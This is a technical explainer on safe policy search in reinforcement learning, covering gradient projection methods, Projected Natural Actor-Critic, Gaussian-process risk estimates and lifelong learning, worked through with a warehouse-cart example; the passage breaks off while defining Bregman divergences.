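# Safe policy search in reinforcement learning with gradient projection and Gaussian-process risk models

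## Policy search, safety constraints and Gaussian processes

Safe policy search is the part of reinforcement learning that aims to improve an agent's behaviour by trial and error without trying anything dangerous. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. A bad trial in a simulator wastes only computing time, but on a physical machine it can break equipment or injure someone. Every version of the behaviour that the learner runs therefore has to be safe, including those it tries before the final one.

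### How a policy improves

Take a warehouse cart that has to drive up to a mark on the floor and stop there. Half a metre beyond the mark is a walkway for pedestrians. The state $s_t$ at control step $t$ consists of the distance $p$ left to the mark and the speed $v$ towards it. The action $a_t$ is the acceleration that the controller commands. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, here

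$$a = \theta_1 p - \theta_2 v,$$

so the cart accelerates in proportion to the distance left and brakes in proportion to its speed. The two gains make up the policy parameters $\theta$. In a neural-network policy, $\theta$ is the list of the network's weights, which can run to millions.

One run of the cart is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory $\tau$. The return $R(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Starting positions, floors and sensor readings vary, so the same $\theta$ produces different returns on different runs. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) therefore defines policy search as the search for the $\theta$ that maximises the expected return $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)\mid\theta]$. The learner runs a policy, records the results, may fit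 a model to them, then picks new parameters and runs again. This can take many runs even when the policy has few parameters. One hand-designed robot policy in the survey, for getting hold of a ball, had four parameters and needed 672 trials.

Policy-gradient methods choose the new parameters by moving $\theta$ in the direction in which expected return rises fastest:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta_k), \qquad \nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(R(\tau) - b_t\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

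Here $\eta$ is a step size and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability (or probability density) of action $a$ in state $s$. The formula therefore needs a random policy, which the cart can get by adding Gaussian noise to each command. The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ points in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and the return weights it, so actions from good episodes become more common. The baseline $b_t$, computed from what happened before $a_t$, reduces the noise in the estimate without shifting its average. The formula does not include the physics of the cart, so the learner can estimate the gradient by averaging over recorded episodes. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same identity holds with any bounded function of the trajectory in place of the return. The learner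 can thus use the same episodes to estimate the gradient of a safety cost or of the probability of an accident.

The plain update doesn't account for the walkway unless the reward includes it. Suppose the gains start at $\theta = (1, 2)$. An ideal cart, whose acceleration exactly equals the command, then rolls up to the mark without passing it. Arriving sooner earns more reward, and weaker braking gets the cart there sooner, so a large gradient step might change the gains to $(1, 0.5)$. Starting from rest, the ideal cart would then overshoot the mark by 44% of its starting distance. If it started two metres away, it would go almost 0.9 metres past the mark, well into the walkway.

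The direction of a plain gradient step also depends on the units chosen for the gains. *A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2002) addressed this by measuring the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. This change is commonly measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_p[\log(p/q)]$, which is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they separate. For a small step $\Delta\theta$, the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the states that the agent visits, is approximately $\tfrac12 \Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$, where $F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta^\top]$ is the Fisher information matrix. The steepest direction under this measure is the natural gradient, $F^{-1}\nabla J$. If only $\theta_1$ varies and the noise on the cart's commands has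 standard deviation $\sigma$, then $F = \mathbb{E}[p^2]/\sigma^2$, so over the same states a given small change in the gain produces about 25 times the KL divergence at $\sigma = 0.1$ as at $\sigma = 0.5$. On a small linear control problem, Kakade's natural gradient reached a given level of performance about a thousand times sooner than the plain gradient. Inverting $F$ takes a lot of computation for a large network, so the usual approach, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is to solve $Fx = \nabla J$ iteratively without writing $F$ out. The natural gradient does not make the cart safe, because a step that is small in KL divergence can still carry the cart over the line.

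### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers use the word "safe" for at least three different properties of a policy, and a guarantee of one doesn't automatically deliver another.

The simplest constraint keeps the parameters inside an approved set. An engineer who models the cart as ideal and starting from rest can prove that it never passes the mark if $\theta_2 \ge 2\sqrt{\theta_1}$. She might then approve the box $0.5 \le \theta_1 \le 1$, $2 \le \theta_2 \le 3$, which lies entirely within that region. Checking a candidate policy against the box requires no driving. But the proof relies on the engineer's model, and a real cart with approved gains can still slide past the mark if the floor is wet or the load is heavy.

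A much more common meaning puts a limit on expected cost. A constrained Markov decision process is a decision problem with states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward, plus a separate cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $h$. The task is to

$$\text{maximise } J(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le h.$$

For the cart, $c$ could be 1 for each control step spent in the walkway and 0 otherwise. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of this version to its compatibility with existing reinforcement learning methods. Expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so a learner can estimate both in the same way and can combine them into a single objective by subtracting a penalty for each unit of cost.

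The strictest of the three concerns whole episodes. Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, fix a set $S$ of safe states and define the safety probability

$$Q(\theta) = \Pr(s_1 \in S,\; s_2 \in S,\; \dots,\; s_T \in S),$$

which must exceed a threshold, here written $q_{\min}$. One step in the walkway spoils the episode, and a hundred steps spoil it no further.

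A policy can meet the expected-cost limit and still fail this test badly. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give an example with a limit of $h = 25$, where 90 of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each. The mean cost is 10, well within the limit. For the cart, this means one trip in ten puts it in the walkway for 100 control steps, so $Q = 0.9$ and the policy fails a requirement of, say, $q_{\min} = 0.95$. A cart that enters the walkway for a single step on every trip has a mean cost of only 1 but a safety probability of zero.

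The gap also appears in trained policies. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on PointGoal1, a simulated navigation task with the same limit of 25, running each final policy for 100 episodes. Only constrained policy optimization had a mean cost under the limit, at 19 averaged over three training runs, but the worst tenth of its episodes had a mean cost of 139.

The two constraints do have a connection. If the cost counts unsafe steps, the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of them:

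$$1 - Q(\theta) \le J_C(\theta).$$

Setting $h = 1 - q_{\min}$ therefore guarantees whole-episode safety. With $q_{\min} = 0.95$, the limit is 0.05, which is five hundred times tighter than 25 and rules out some policies that meet the whole-episode standard. For example, a cart that enters the walkway on 1% of trips, but stays there for a hundred steps each time, has $Q = 0.99$ and a mean cost of 1.

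Mestres and colleagues tried to constrain $Q$ directly and found that learning tended to stall, possibly because an all-or-nothing signal per episode carries so little information. For their robot experiments they went back to a cost that accumulates step by step, with a limit based on the inequality above. Wachi and colleagues also describe solving the problem directly as hard and note that most earlier work relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

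*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, every policy selected during learning keeps its expected cost within the limit. This probability is over the randomness of the learning process. The theorem does not bound the chance that a particular episode exceeds the limit, as the paper states explicitly.

### Gaussian-process regression

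To estimate $Q(\theta)$ before running a policy, a learner needs a model that predicts what will happen and how far off that prediction might be. Gaussian processes are popular because they give both in closed form.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. In the formal definition of Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, the second chapter of their textbook on the subject, it is a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. The random variables are the values $f(x)$ of an unknown function at different inputs. A kernel $k(x, x')$ fixes how strongly the values at two inputs go together, and the usual one is the squared exponential:

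$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big).$$

The function has nearly the same value at nearby inputs, and its values at distant inputs are nearly independent. The length-scale $\ell$ sets the distance over which values remain correlated, and $\sigma_f$ sets how far the function typically deviates from its prior mean, which most users set to zero.

Now suppose the learner has observed outputs $y = (y_1,\dots,y_n)$ at inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. Write $K$ for the matrix of kernel values between the observed inputs, and $k_*$ for the vector of kernel values between them and a new input $x_*$. Conditioning on the data gives a Gaussian prediction for $f(x_*)$ with

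$$\text{mean } k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance } k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

The posterior mean is a weighted combination of the observed outputs. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus the amount explained by the data.

Here is a small case with the cart. Let $x$ be the commanded acceleration and $f(x)$ the change in speed that the real cart shows over one control step, both in convenient units. Two trials gave 0.8 at $x = 1$ and 1.2 at $x = 2$. Take $\sigma_f = \ell = 1$ and $\sigma_n^2 = 0.01$. The kernel value between the two inputs is $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$, so

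$$K + \sigma_n^2 I = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.607 \\ 0.607 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a new command $x_* = 3$ the kernel values are $k_* = (e^{-2}, e^{-1/2}) \approx (0.135, 0.607)$. The formulas give a mean of 0.69 and a variance of 0.55, which is a standard deviation of 0.74. Suppose also that the wheels slip if the speed changes by more than 1.5 in one step. The Gaussian prediction turns directly into a risk:

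| Command $x_*$ | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Chance that $f(x_*) > 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.09 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7% |

Between the two trials, the standard deviation of the model's prediction is fairly small. One unit beyond them it is roughly four times as large, and at $x_* = 5$ it is back at the prior value of 1.

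In the last column, the hardest command implausibly comes out as less risky than the middle one. This happens because the mean has also fallen back to its prior value of zero, so the 7% reflects the prior and almost nothing about the cart. Wide error bars far from the data do offer protection, but how much depends on assumptions the user made before collecting any data.

The length-scale matters at least as much. With $\ell = 3$ and the same two trials, the standard deviation at $x_* = 3$ drops from 0.74 to 0.24. Users normally set $\ell$, $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_n$ by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outputs under the model, but a few points may not determine these settings well. Once they are fixed, the variance depends only on where the inputs lie, so a surprising result widens the error bars only if the learner refits the settings. With the settings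 unchanged, every standard deviation in the table would be the same if the trial at $x = 2$ had given 5 instead of 1.2.

### Correcting the update or predicting the risk

Gradient-projection methods keep a learner from running a dangerous policy by correcting its parameter updates. The learner takes a gradient step, and if the new parameters fall outside the feasible set, it moves them to the closest point in the set of parameters that satisfy the safety constraint. This is easy when the constraint is an approved range for each controller gain. When the constraint is a limit on expected cost, the learner has to estimate the boundary of the feasible set from the episodes it has already run.

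Gaussian-process methods evaluate a policy before running it. Polymenakos and colleagues fit a model of how the state changes from one step to the next, chain its predictions across an episode (approximating each predicted state by a Gaussian), and compute $Q(\theta)$ from the result. If the predicted probability is too low, the policy doesn't run and the search continues inside the model. Other methods model the outcome directly as a function of $\theta$, without modeling the dynamics. In both cases, safety depends on error bars like those in the table, which may be too narrow for the real cart.

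## Projecting onto a safe set known in advance

Engineers sometimes know which policies are safe before any learning starts. In *Projected Natural Actor-Critic*, Thomas, Dabney and colleagues (2013) give the example of PID controllers, the most widely used controllers in industry. A PID controller computes a command from the current error, its sum over time and its rate of change, each weighted by a gain. Given a model of the machine, engineers can work out which gains keep it stable. Thomas and colleagues want the learner to search for the best gains without ever leaving that set, even for one trial.

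Their other example is electrical stimulation of the muscles, which can restore some arm movement to people with a spinal cord injury. Arms differ in length, strength and fatigue, and one controller tuned on a simulation of an ideal arm had to be retuned by hand for a person with spasticity in the biceps. A learner could do the tuning over a few hundred two-second reaching movements, but some stimulations could dislocate the arm. Nobody has an accurate model of each patient's arm, but an engineer can still specify cautious limits on the controller's gains.

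The warehouse cart's approved box, $0.5 \le \theta_1 \le 1$ and $2 \le \theta_2 \le 3$, is a safe set known in advance. Suppose the policy gradient at gains $(0.8, 2.3)$ is $(1, -3)$, so accelerating harder and braking less would increase the cart's reward. A step of size 0.2 leads to $(1.0, 1.7)$, which is outside the box. The learner can either move along the boundary once it reaches it, or take the whole step and then move the resulting point back into the box.

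### Moving along the boundary

J. B. Rosen's gradient projection method of 1960 moves along the boundary. It minimises a function $f$ under linear constraints, starting from a point that satisfies them. Murty, in *Linear constrained NLP algorithms*, a set of lecture slides, lays out the steps:

1. Find the active constraints, meaning those that hold with equality at the current point. If there are none, move in the direction $-\nabla f$.
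2. Otherwise, stack the coefficients of the active constraints as the rows of a matrix $A$, compute $P = I - A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1}A$, and move in the direction $-P\nabla f$. Multiplying by $P$ removes the part of the step that would cross an active constraint.
3. Work out how far this direction stays feasible, and go to the lowest value of $f$ on that stretch.
4. If $P\nabla f = 0$, compute the multipliers $(AA^\top)^{-1}A\nabla f$. With constraints written as $a^\top x \ge b$, a negative multiplier means that $f$ would fall if the point moved off that constraint into the interior. Drop the constraint with the most negative multiplier and repeat. If no inequality has a negative multiplier, stop.

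The cart's learner maximises $J$, so it follows $+\nabla J$. From $(0.8, 2.3)$ it can go as far as $(0.9, 2)$, where the braking gain reaches its lower limit. That limit is now active, so $P$ removes the second component of the gradient, and the next move raises $\theta_1$ along the edge of the box. Every point on the way is approved. *Global convergence of Rosen's gradient projection method* (1989) settled whether the method always converges, which had been an open question for decades.

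Uchibe and Doya (2009), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, built Rosen's projection into a reinforcement learner. Their agent maximises the long-run average of one reward while the averages of several others have to stay above thresholds. It estimates every average and its gradient from experience, and after each episode it makes the update

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta_1 P g_1 + \eta_d\, d,$$

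where $g_1$ is the gradient of the main reward, $P$ removes the part of $g_1$ that lies along the gradients of the active constraints, and $d$ is a restoration move that pushes the parameters back towards the feasible set after a violation. Rosen's method for linear constraints has no need of $d$. Here the boundaries are generally curved and the learner has only estimates of them, so a move along the estimated boundary can end outside.

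On average over 20 runs of a small decision problem with three states and nine policy parameters, this learner met all the constraints early in training and found the optimal policy. A learner that switched between the gradient of the main reward and those of the constraints took longer to meet the constraints and never maximised the main reward. One that maximised the sum of all the rewards broke one constraint throughout. In a second simulation, a two-link robot arm had to avoid a star-shaped object. It touched the object early in training and learned to avoid it after about a thousand episodes. With estimated constraints, then, the projection guides the learner towards the feasible set but does not keep every trial inside it. Thomas and colleagues can require the learner to stay inside the set because they assume that the set is known.

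### Stepping first and moving the point back

The other approach takes the whole step and then replaces the result with the closest feasible point. Bertsekas (1976), in *On the Goldstein-Levitin-Polyak Gradient Projection Method*, credits it to Goldstein in 1964 and, independently, to Levitin and Polyak a year later. When the feasible set is a box, clipping each gain to its range gives the closest point, so $(1.0, 1.7)$ becomes $(1.0, 2)$. The cart's gains reach this point in a single update, while Rosen's method has to stop at $(0.9, 2)$ and continue with another update.

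Stepping first saves little with two gains, but it saves more as the number of constraints grows. Bertsekas (1982) points out in *Projected Newton Methods for Optimization Problems with Simple Constraints* that methods in Rosen's style typically need at least 1,000 iterations if 1,000 constraints are active at the solution and the search begins in the interior. The drawback of stepping first is that the projection can be slow to compute. It is easy for boxes and spheres, but a general set with flat sides requires solving a quadratic program (minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints) at every update.

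There is also a less obvious problem, and it affects exactly the learners that use the natural gradient. Clipping finds the closest point in ordinary (Euclidean) distance between gains, whereas the natural gradient uses the Fisher information matrix $F$. Bertsekas's 1982 paper shows what can go wrong when the two don't match: if an algorithm multiplies the gradient by an arbitrary positive definite matrix and then projects in the ordinary way, there may be no step size at all that improves the objective. Clipping to a box does work when the matrix is diagonal. The cart's isn't. For its policy with Gaussian noise,

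$$F = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} \mathbb{E}[p^2] & -\mathbb{E}[pv] \\ -\mathbb{E}[pv] & \mathbb{E}[v^2]\end{pmatrix},$$

and $\mathbb{E}[pv]$ is positive because the cart is moving towards the mark for most of the time that it has distance left to cover.

The remedy is to project with the same measure of distance used to compute the step. Schmidt, Kim and Sra, in *Projected Newton-type Methods in Machine Learning*, trace this idea to Levitin and Polyak's 1966 work on Newton's method, where the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) defines the distance. Thomas and colleagues derived the version for policy search, which uses the Fisher matrix instead.

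### Projected Natural Actor-Critic

Their derivation goes through mirror descent, a family of algorithms for minimising a function $f(x)$. Each member of the family has its own strongly convex function $\psi$, and the update is

$$x_{k+1} = \nabla\psi^*\big(\nabla\psi(x_k) - \alpha_k \nabla f(x_k)\big), \qquad \psi^*(y) = \max_x\{x^\top y - \psi(x)\}.$$

The gradient $\nabla\psi$ maps the point into the space where gradients live, the algorithm takes its step there, and $\nabla\psi^*$ maps the result back. Now choose $\psi_k(x) = \tfrac12 x^\top G_k x$ for a positive definite matrix $G_k$. Then $\nabla\psi_k(x) = G_k x$. The maximum in the definition of $\psi_k^*$ occurs at $x = G_k^{-1}y$, which gives $\nabla\psi_k^*(y) = G_k^{-1}y$. Substituting both into the update,

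$$x_{k+1} = G_k^{-1}\big(G_k x_k - \alpha_k\nabla f(x_k)\big) = x_k - \alpha_k G_k^{-1}\nabla f(x_k).$$

With $G_k = F(\theta_k)$ this is the natural gradient step. Natural gradient descent is therefore a special case of mirror descent.

The detour is useful because mirror descent already has a standard way of handling constraints. To keep $x$ in a closed convex set $X$, one adds to $\psi_k$ a term that is zero inside $X$ and infinite outside. Working through the same algebra then gives

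$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_X^{G_k}\big(x_k - \alpha_k G_k^{-1}\nabla f(x_k)\big), \qquad \Pi_X^{G}(y) = \arg\min_{x \in X}\ \tfrac12 (y-x)^\top G\,(y-x).$$

The rule is therefore to take the natural step and then project in the same metric. The two operations can also be combined by choosing $x_{k+1}$ as the point of $X$ that minimises $\alpha_k \nabla f(x_k)^\top x + \tfrac12 (x-x_k)^\top G_k (x-x_k)$, which trades progress on $f$ against distance from the current point.

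For policy search the learner maximises $J$, and the update becomes $\theta_{k+1} = \Pi_\Theta^{F(\theta_k)}(\theta_k + \alpha_k w_k)$, where $\Theta$ is the feasible set and $w_k$ is an estimate of the natural gradient. Algorithms that compute $w_k$ with the help of a learned value function are called natural actor-critics (the policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic), hence the name Projected Natural Actor-Critic, or PNAC. If linear inequalities $A\theta \le b$ define the feasible set, projecting a point $y$ is the quadratic program

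$$\text{minimise } -y^\top F\theta + \tfrac12\theta^\top F\theta \quad\text{subject to } A\theta \le b.$$

Some natural actor-critics never form $F$, but the learner can keep a running estimate of it. The estimate starts as a multiple of the identity matrix, and at each time step the learner mixes in the outer product of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ with itself.

For the cart, the squared Fisher distance between two settings of the gains is proportional to the mean squared difference between the accelerations they command. PNAC therefore replaces rejected gains with the approved gains whose commands are closest to theirs. Suppose an update from $(0.8, 2)$ proposes $(0.8, 1.7)$. Clipping returns $(0.8, 2)$. For an ideal cart that starts from rest, the Fisher projection returns $(0.9, 2)$. Both methods raise the braking gain by the required 0.3, but the Fisher projection also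 raises the other gain by 0.1 to cancel part of the extra braking.

### Why the two distances have to match

Thomas and colleagues prove that projected natural gradient descent has the same fixed points as ordinary projected gradient descent. A fixed point is a point the algorithm stays at once it gets there. The proof uses the normal cone $N_X(x)$, the set of directions that point out of $X$ at $x$. Formally, these are the vectors $z$ with $z^\top(x'-x)\le 0$ for every $x'$ in $X$.

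A point $x$ is the $G$-projection of $y$ exactly when $G(y-x)$ lies in $N_X(x)$. For a natural gradient step from $x$, we have $y - x = -\alpha G^{-1}\nabla f(x)$. Multiplying by $G$ cancels the inverse, which leaves the condition $-\nabla f(x) \in N_X(x)$. This condition does not depend on $G$ and is also the fixed-point condition for ordinary projected gradient descent. If the projection is Euclidean, the $G^{-1}$ remains, and the algorithm can move away from the optimum.

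The paper's example shows this happening. The task is to minimise

$$f(x) = x_1^2 + 0.01x_2^2 - 0.2x_1 - 0.1x_2 \quad\text{subject to } x_1, x_2 \ge 0,\ \ x_1 + x_2 \le 1.$$

Without constraints, the minimum would be at $(0.1, 5)$, far outside the triangle. The constrained optimum is the point on the sloping edge where the two components of the gradient are equal: $2x_1 - 0.2 = 0.02x_2 - 0.1$. Together with $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, this gives $x^* \approx (0.059, 0.941)$, where both components are about $-0.081$.

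An ordinary gradient step from $x^*$ goes in the direction $(0.081, 0.081)$, at right angles to the edge, so the Euclidean projection returns it to $x^*$. For the natural gradient, Thomas and colleagues use $G = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$, which matches the curvature of $f$. This changes the step direction to $(0.081, 8.12)$, almost parallel to the $x_2$ axis. With a step size of 0.01, the new point is $(0.060, 1.022)$, whose coordinates sum to 1.082. The Euclidean projection removes the excess over 1 by subtracting 0.041 from each coordinate, giving $(0.019, 0.981)$. The next update ends at the corner $(0, 1)$, and the algorithm stays there. A smaller step size only slows this process, because the net movement from every point on this edge is towards that corner.

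In the matching metric, a change in $x_2$ counts a hundredth as much as an equal change in $x_1$. Projecting in this metric therefore subtracts 0.0008 from $x_1$ and 0.081 from $x_2$, which returns the point exactly to $x^*$.

The loss in this example is small, since $f$ is $-0.0936$ at the optimum and $-0.0900$ at the corner. But the corner is the worst point on the part of the edge that joins it to the optimum. If the feasible set were only that part, the mismatched algorithm would converge to the worst feasible solution and the matched one to the best. *PNKH-B* (2020), which presents a method for large optimisation problems with bounds on the variables, includes a similar two-dimensional example in which the Euclidean version gets stuck at a suboptimal point.

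The lemma describes where the algorithm can stop, but not how fast it gets there, and it doesn't guarantee the highest return when there are several local peaks. It also assumes an accurate natural gradient. Several popular natural actor-critics have a systematic bias in their estimates, so Thomas and colleagues ran their experiments with an unbiased variant. In *PPO in the Fisher–Rao geometry*, Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch (2025) have since proved a convergence rate for a projected natural gradient whose projection uses the matching metric. After $n$ updates, the shortfall in return is at most a constant divided by $n$. Their result requires exact gradients and policies whose action probabilities are linear in the parameters. Their projection only keeps those probabilities valid, so the theorem supports matching the projection's metric to the gradient's but doesn't cover a safety constraint.

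The choice of distance also matters for learners that use Bregman divergences (a family of distance-like measures) to project over a sequence of tasks. It matters too for learners that project onto an estimated cost limit using either ordinary distance or KL divergence.

### A simulated arm and a balancing robot

Thomas and colleagues tested PNAC in two simulations. The first used a detailed biomechanical model of a human arm with two joints and six muscles. In each two-second episode, the controller had to move the arm from a random position to a random target, and the reward penalised errors in the joint angles and strong muscle stimulation. The safety constraints were linear limits on certain pairs of gains, meant to limit the forces on the upper arm bone. The researchers trained an unconstrained learner, PNAC, and a version of PNAC with Euclidean projection ten times each, for a million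 episodes per run.

The unconstrained learner had the highest mean return over the last 250,000 episodes. It had converged to gains in the dangerous region, which reached the target quickly and with little total muscle force but could cause short, large spikes of force around the shoulder. PNAC came second and the Euclidean version last. Those two had the same feasible set, so the gap between them came from the Euclidean version's wrong projection. "Safe" here means that the gains satisfied the limits. The simulator doesn't model dislocation, so the experiment can't show that the limits prevent injuries.

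The best policy was outside the feasible set in the arm study but inside it in the other study, which simulated a two-armed robot called uBot-5. The robot had to keep its balance while its upper body moved at random. Its controller had only two gains, and the researchers cautiously estimated the region of gains in which it should never fall. Over 20 trials of 100 episodes each, the robot never fell with PNAC. The unconstrained learner often left the region, and the robot fell. In one typical trial the robot fell four times, and each time the large penalty for falling quickly moved the gains back into the region. Both learners finished with safe gains, so they differed only in the policies they ran during learning.

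Still, the absence of falls is stronger evidence for the safety of the region than for the value of the projection, because a learner that refused any update leading out of the region wouldn't have fallen either. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Projected Natural Actor-Critic*, asked for a comparison with a similar method that rejects dangerous actions and samples new ones, but the paper doesn't include one. The arm study is better evidence for the Fisher projection itself.

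### Where the safe set comes from

If $\Theta$ is closed and convex, every parameter vector PNAC produces lies in $\Theta$. This holds however noisy the gradient is, because the projection is the last step of each update. A bad estimate of $F$ reduces performance but can't put the parameters outside the set.

The method assumes that the policies in $\Theta$ are safe, and for the cart a wet floor is enough to make this false. The guarantee also covers only the gains, not the random noise that the learner adds to each command to explore. An engineer who wants to cover that noise has to allow for it when defining $\Theta$.

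Requiring the safe set to be convex is also a restriction. The cart's exact no-overshoot region, $\theta_2 \ge 2\sqrt{\theta_1}$, is not convex because it contains $(0.04, 0.4)$ and $(1, 2)$ but not their midpoint $(0.52, 1.2)$. The approved box is a convex subset of this region. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) note in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* that the set of stabilising parameters is in general nonconvex, even for linear controllers on linear systems.

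The strongest objection is that nobody can write down the safe set for most modern policies. An engineer can draw the region for a policy with two gains. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes a robot run by a neural network, where the user has to choose a feasible set of networks with the same structure and different weights. Individual weights don't have meanings that would let the user set a safe range for each one. The reviewer who asked about rejecting actions also doubted that people could easily describe such knowledge for more complex systems. Another reviewer asked how much computation the projection takes and what happens when the constraints aren't linear. Both questions are harder for neural networks. With a million weights, the full Fisher matrix has $10^{12}$ entries.

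The main response has been to compute the safe set instead of asking an engineer for it, as control theorists have done for stability. Gu and colleagues start from a known linear model of the machine and derive a convex set of network weights that provably return the machine to its resting state. Their learner alternates gradient steps with projections onto that set. An extension covers nonlinear machines and needs only partial knowledge of the model. In simulations that included steering a vehicle and regulating the frequency of a power grid, it reached higher rewards than the plain policy gradient with fewer samples. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) also alternates learning with projection, after finding the direct projection problem nonconvex and therefore intractable.

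But the cart needs more than stability, because even the overshooting gains $(1, 0.5)$ are stable. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) sets conditions on the weights that also keep the state inside a certified region at every step. If that region excludes the walkway, these conditions rule out the accident.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) needs much less knowledge of the machine. It starts with a network that is already safe on one task and a function that labels each action in each state as safe or unsafe. An action counts as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. The algorithm lists every state that has an unsafe action, then looks for the largest box of weights around the starting network in which every network ranks a safe action highest in all of those states. It checks a whole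 box at once by passing intervals instead of single numbers through the network, which bounds the outputs of every network in the box. The learner can then train on a new task with any gradient method, as long as it clips the weights back into the box after each update.

In two small grid worlds, the adapted networks stayed provably safe on the original task, while networks trained with a penalty for drifting from their old weights lost the safe behaviour. This answers the objection, but so far only narrowly. The certificate covers only the network's preferred actions on the original task, not the new task or the random actions the network tries while learning. The interval bounds also get looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the box. The labels look only one step ahead, which suits a grid, where an agent can stop at once. But a cart at full speed just short of the walkway has no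 safe action left, so no network could pass the test in that state. The engineer would have to rule out such states beforehand, which requires a model of how the cart brakes.

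## Projection across a sequence of tasks, with a regret bound

SafeAdapt transfers a safe network from one task to a second. A robot in service for years faces many tasks, returns to old ones, and should need fewer trials on each new one. *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, 2015) presents a learner for this setting, which it calls lifelong reinforcement learning. The learner shares knowledge between tasks and projects each task's policy onto a set of approved parameters. Unlike Projected Natural Actor-Critic, it has a bound on regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed feasible choice in hindsight.

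### Sharing parameters between tasks

Suppose the warehouse has a fleet of carts with different weights. Each cart is a task $t$ with its own $d$ policy parameters, which the paper writes as $\alpha_t$. Bou Ammar and colleagues require them to have the form

$$\alpha_t = L s_t,$$

where all tasks share the $d \times k$ matrix $L$ and each task has its own $k$ coefficients $s_t$. The columns of $L$ are reusable patterns of gains, and $s_t$ sets how much of each pattern the task uses. If $k$ is much smaller than $d$, a new task has only a few numbers to learn.

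Each task also has linear safety constraints $A_t\alpha_t \le b_t$. The matrix $A_t$ is square, so a policy with two gains gets two limits. For the carts, take $\theta_1 \le 1$ and $\theta_2 \ge 2$. Two further constraints keep the eigenvalues of $LL^\top$ between $p$ and $q$. The upper one stops $L$ from growing without limit. The lower one stops its columns from fading, which would force the coefficients to become huge. (If $k < d$, then $LL^\top$ always has some zero eigenvalues, so the lower bound only makes sense for $L^\top L$, the matrix that the algorithm actually works with.)

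Sharing $L$ is risky because an update for one cart changes the gains of the others. Let $L$ have the single column $(0.4, 1)$. A light cart with $s = 2.5$ gets gains $(1, 2.5)$ and a heavy one with $s = 2$ gets $(0.8, 2)$, so both meet the limits. Suppose trials with the heavy cart change $L$ to $(0.45, 1)$. The heavy cart's gains become $(0.9, 2)$, which still meet the limits. The light cart's become $(1.125, 2.5)$, which break the first limit, although nobody has driven the light cart in the meantime. The learner therefore has to project the policies of all the tasks it has seen after every update. The closest permitted coefficient for the light cart is about 2.22, which gives gains of $(1, 2.22)$.

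### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm needs to know the total number of rounds $R$ in advance. It starts with all coefficients at zero and a diagonal $L$ that satisfies the eigenvalue bounds. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The learner receives a task, which may be new or old, and collects trajectories from it.
2. It ignores the safety limits and minimises the weighted losses of all rounds so far plus a regulariser, $\psi(L,S) = \mu_1\|S\|^2 + \mu_2\|L\|^2$, where $S$ collects the coefficients of all tasks. It does this by updating $L$ with $S$ fixed, then $S$ with $L$ fixed, and repeating. For Gaussian policies each half has a closed-form solution. Call the result $(\tilde L, \tilde S)$.
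3. It projects $(\tilde L, \tilde S)$ onto the feasible set, first solving for $L$ and then for the coefficients.

The projection uses a Bregman divergence. For a convex function $\psi$ this is

$$D_\psi(x, y) = \psi(x) - \psi(y) - \nabla\psi(y)^\top(x-y),$$

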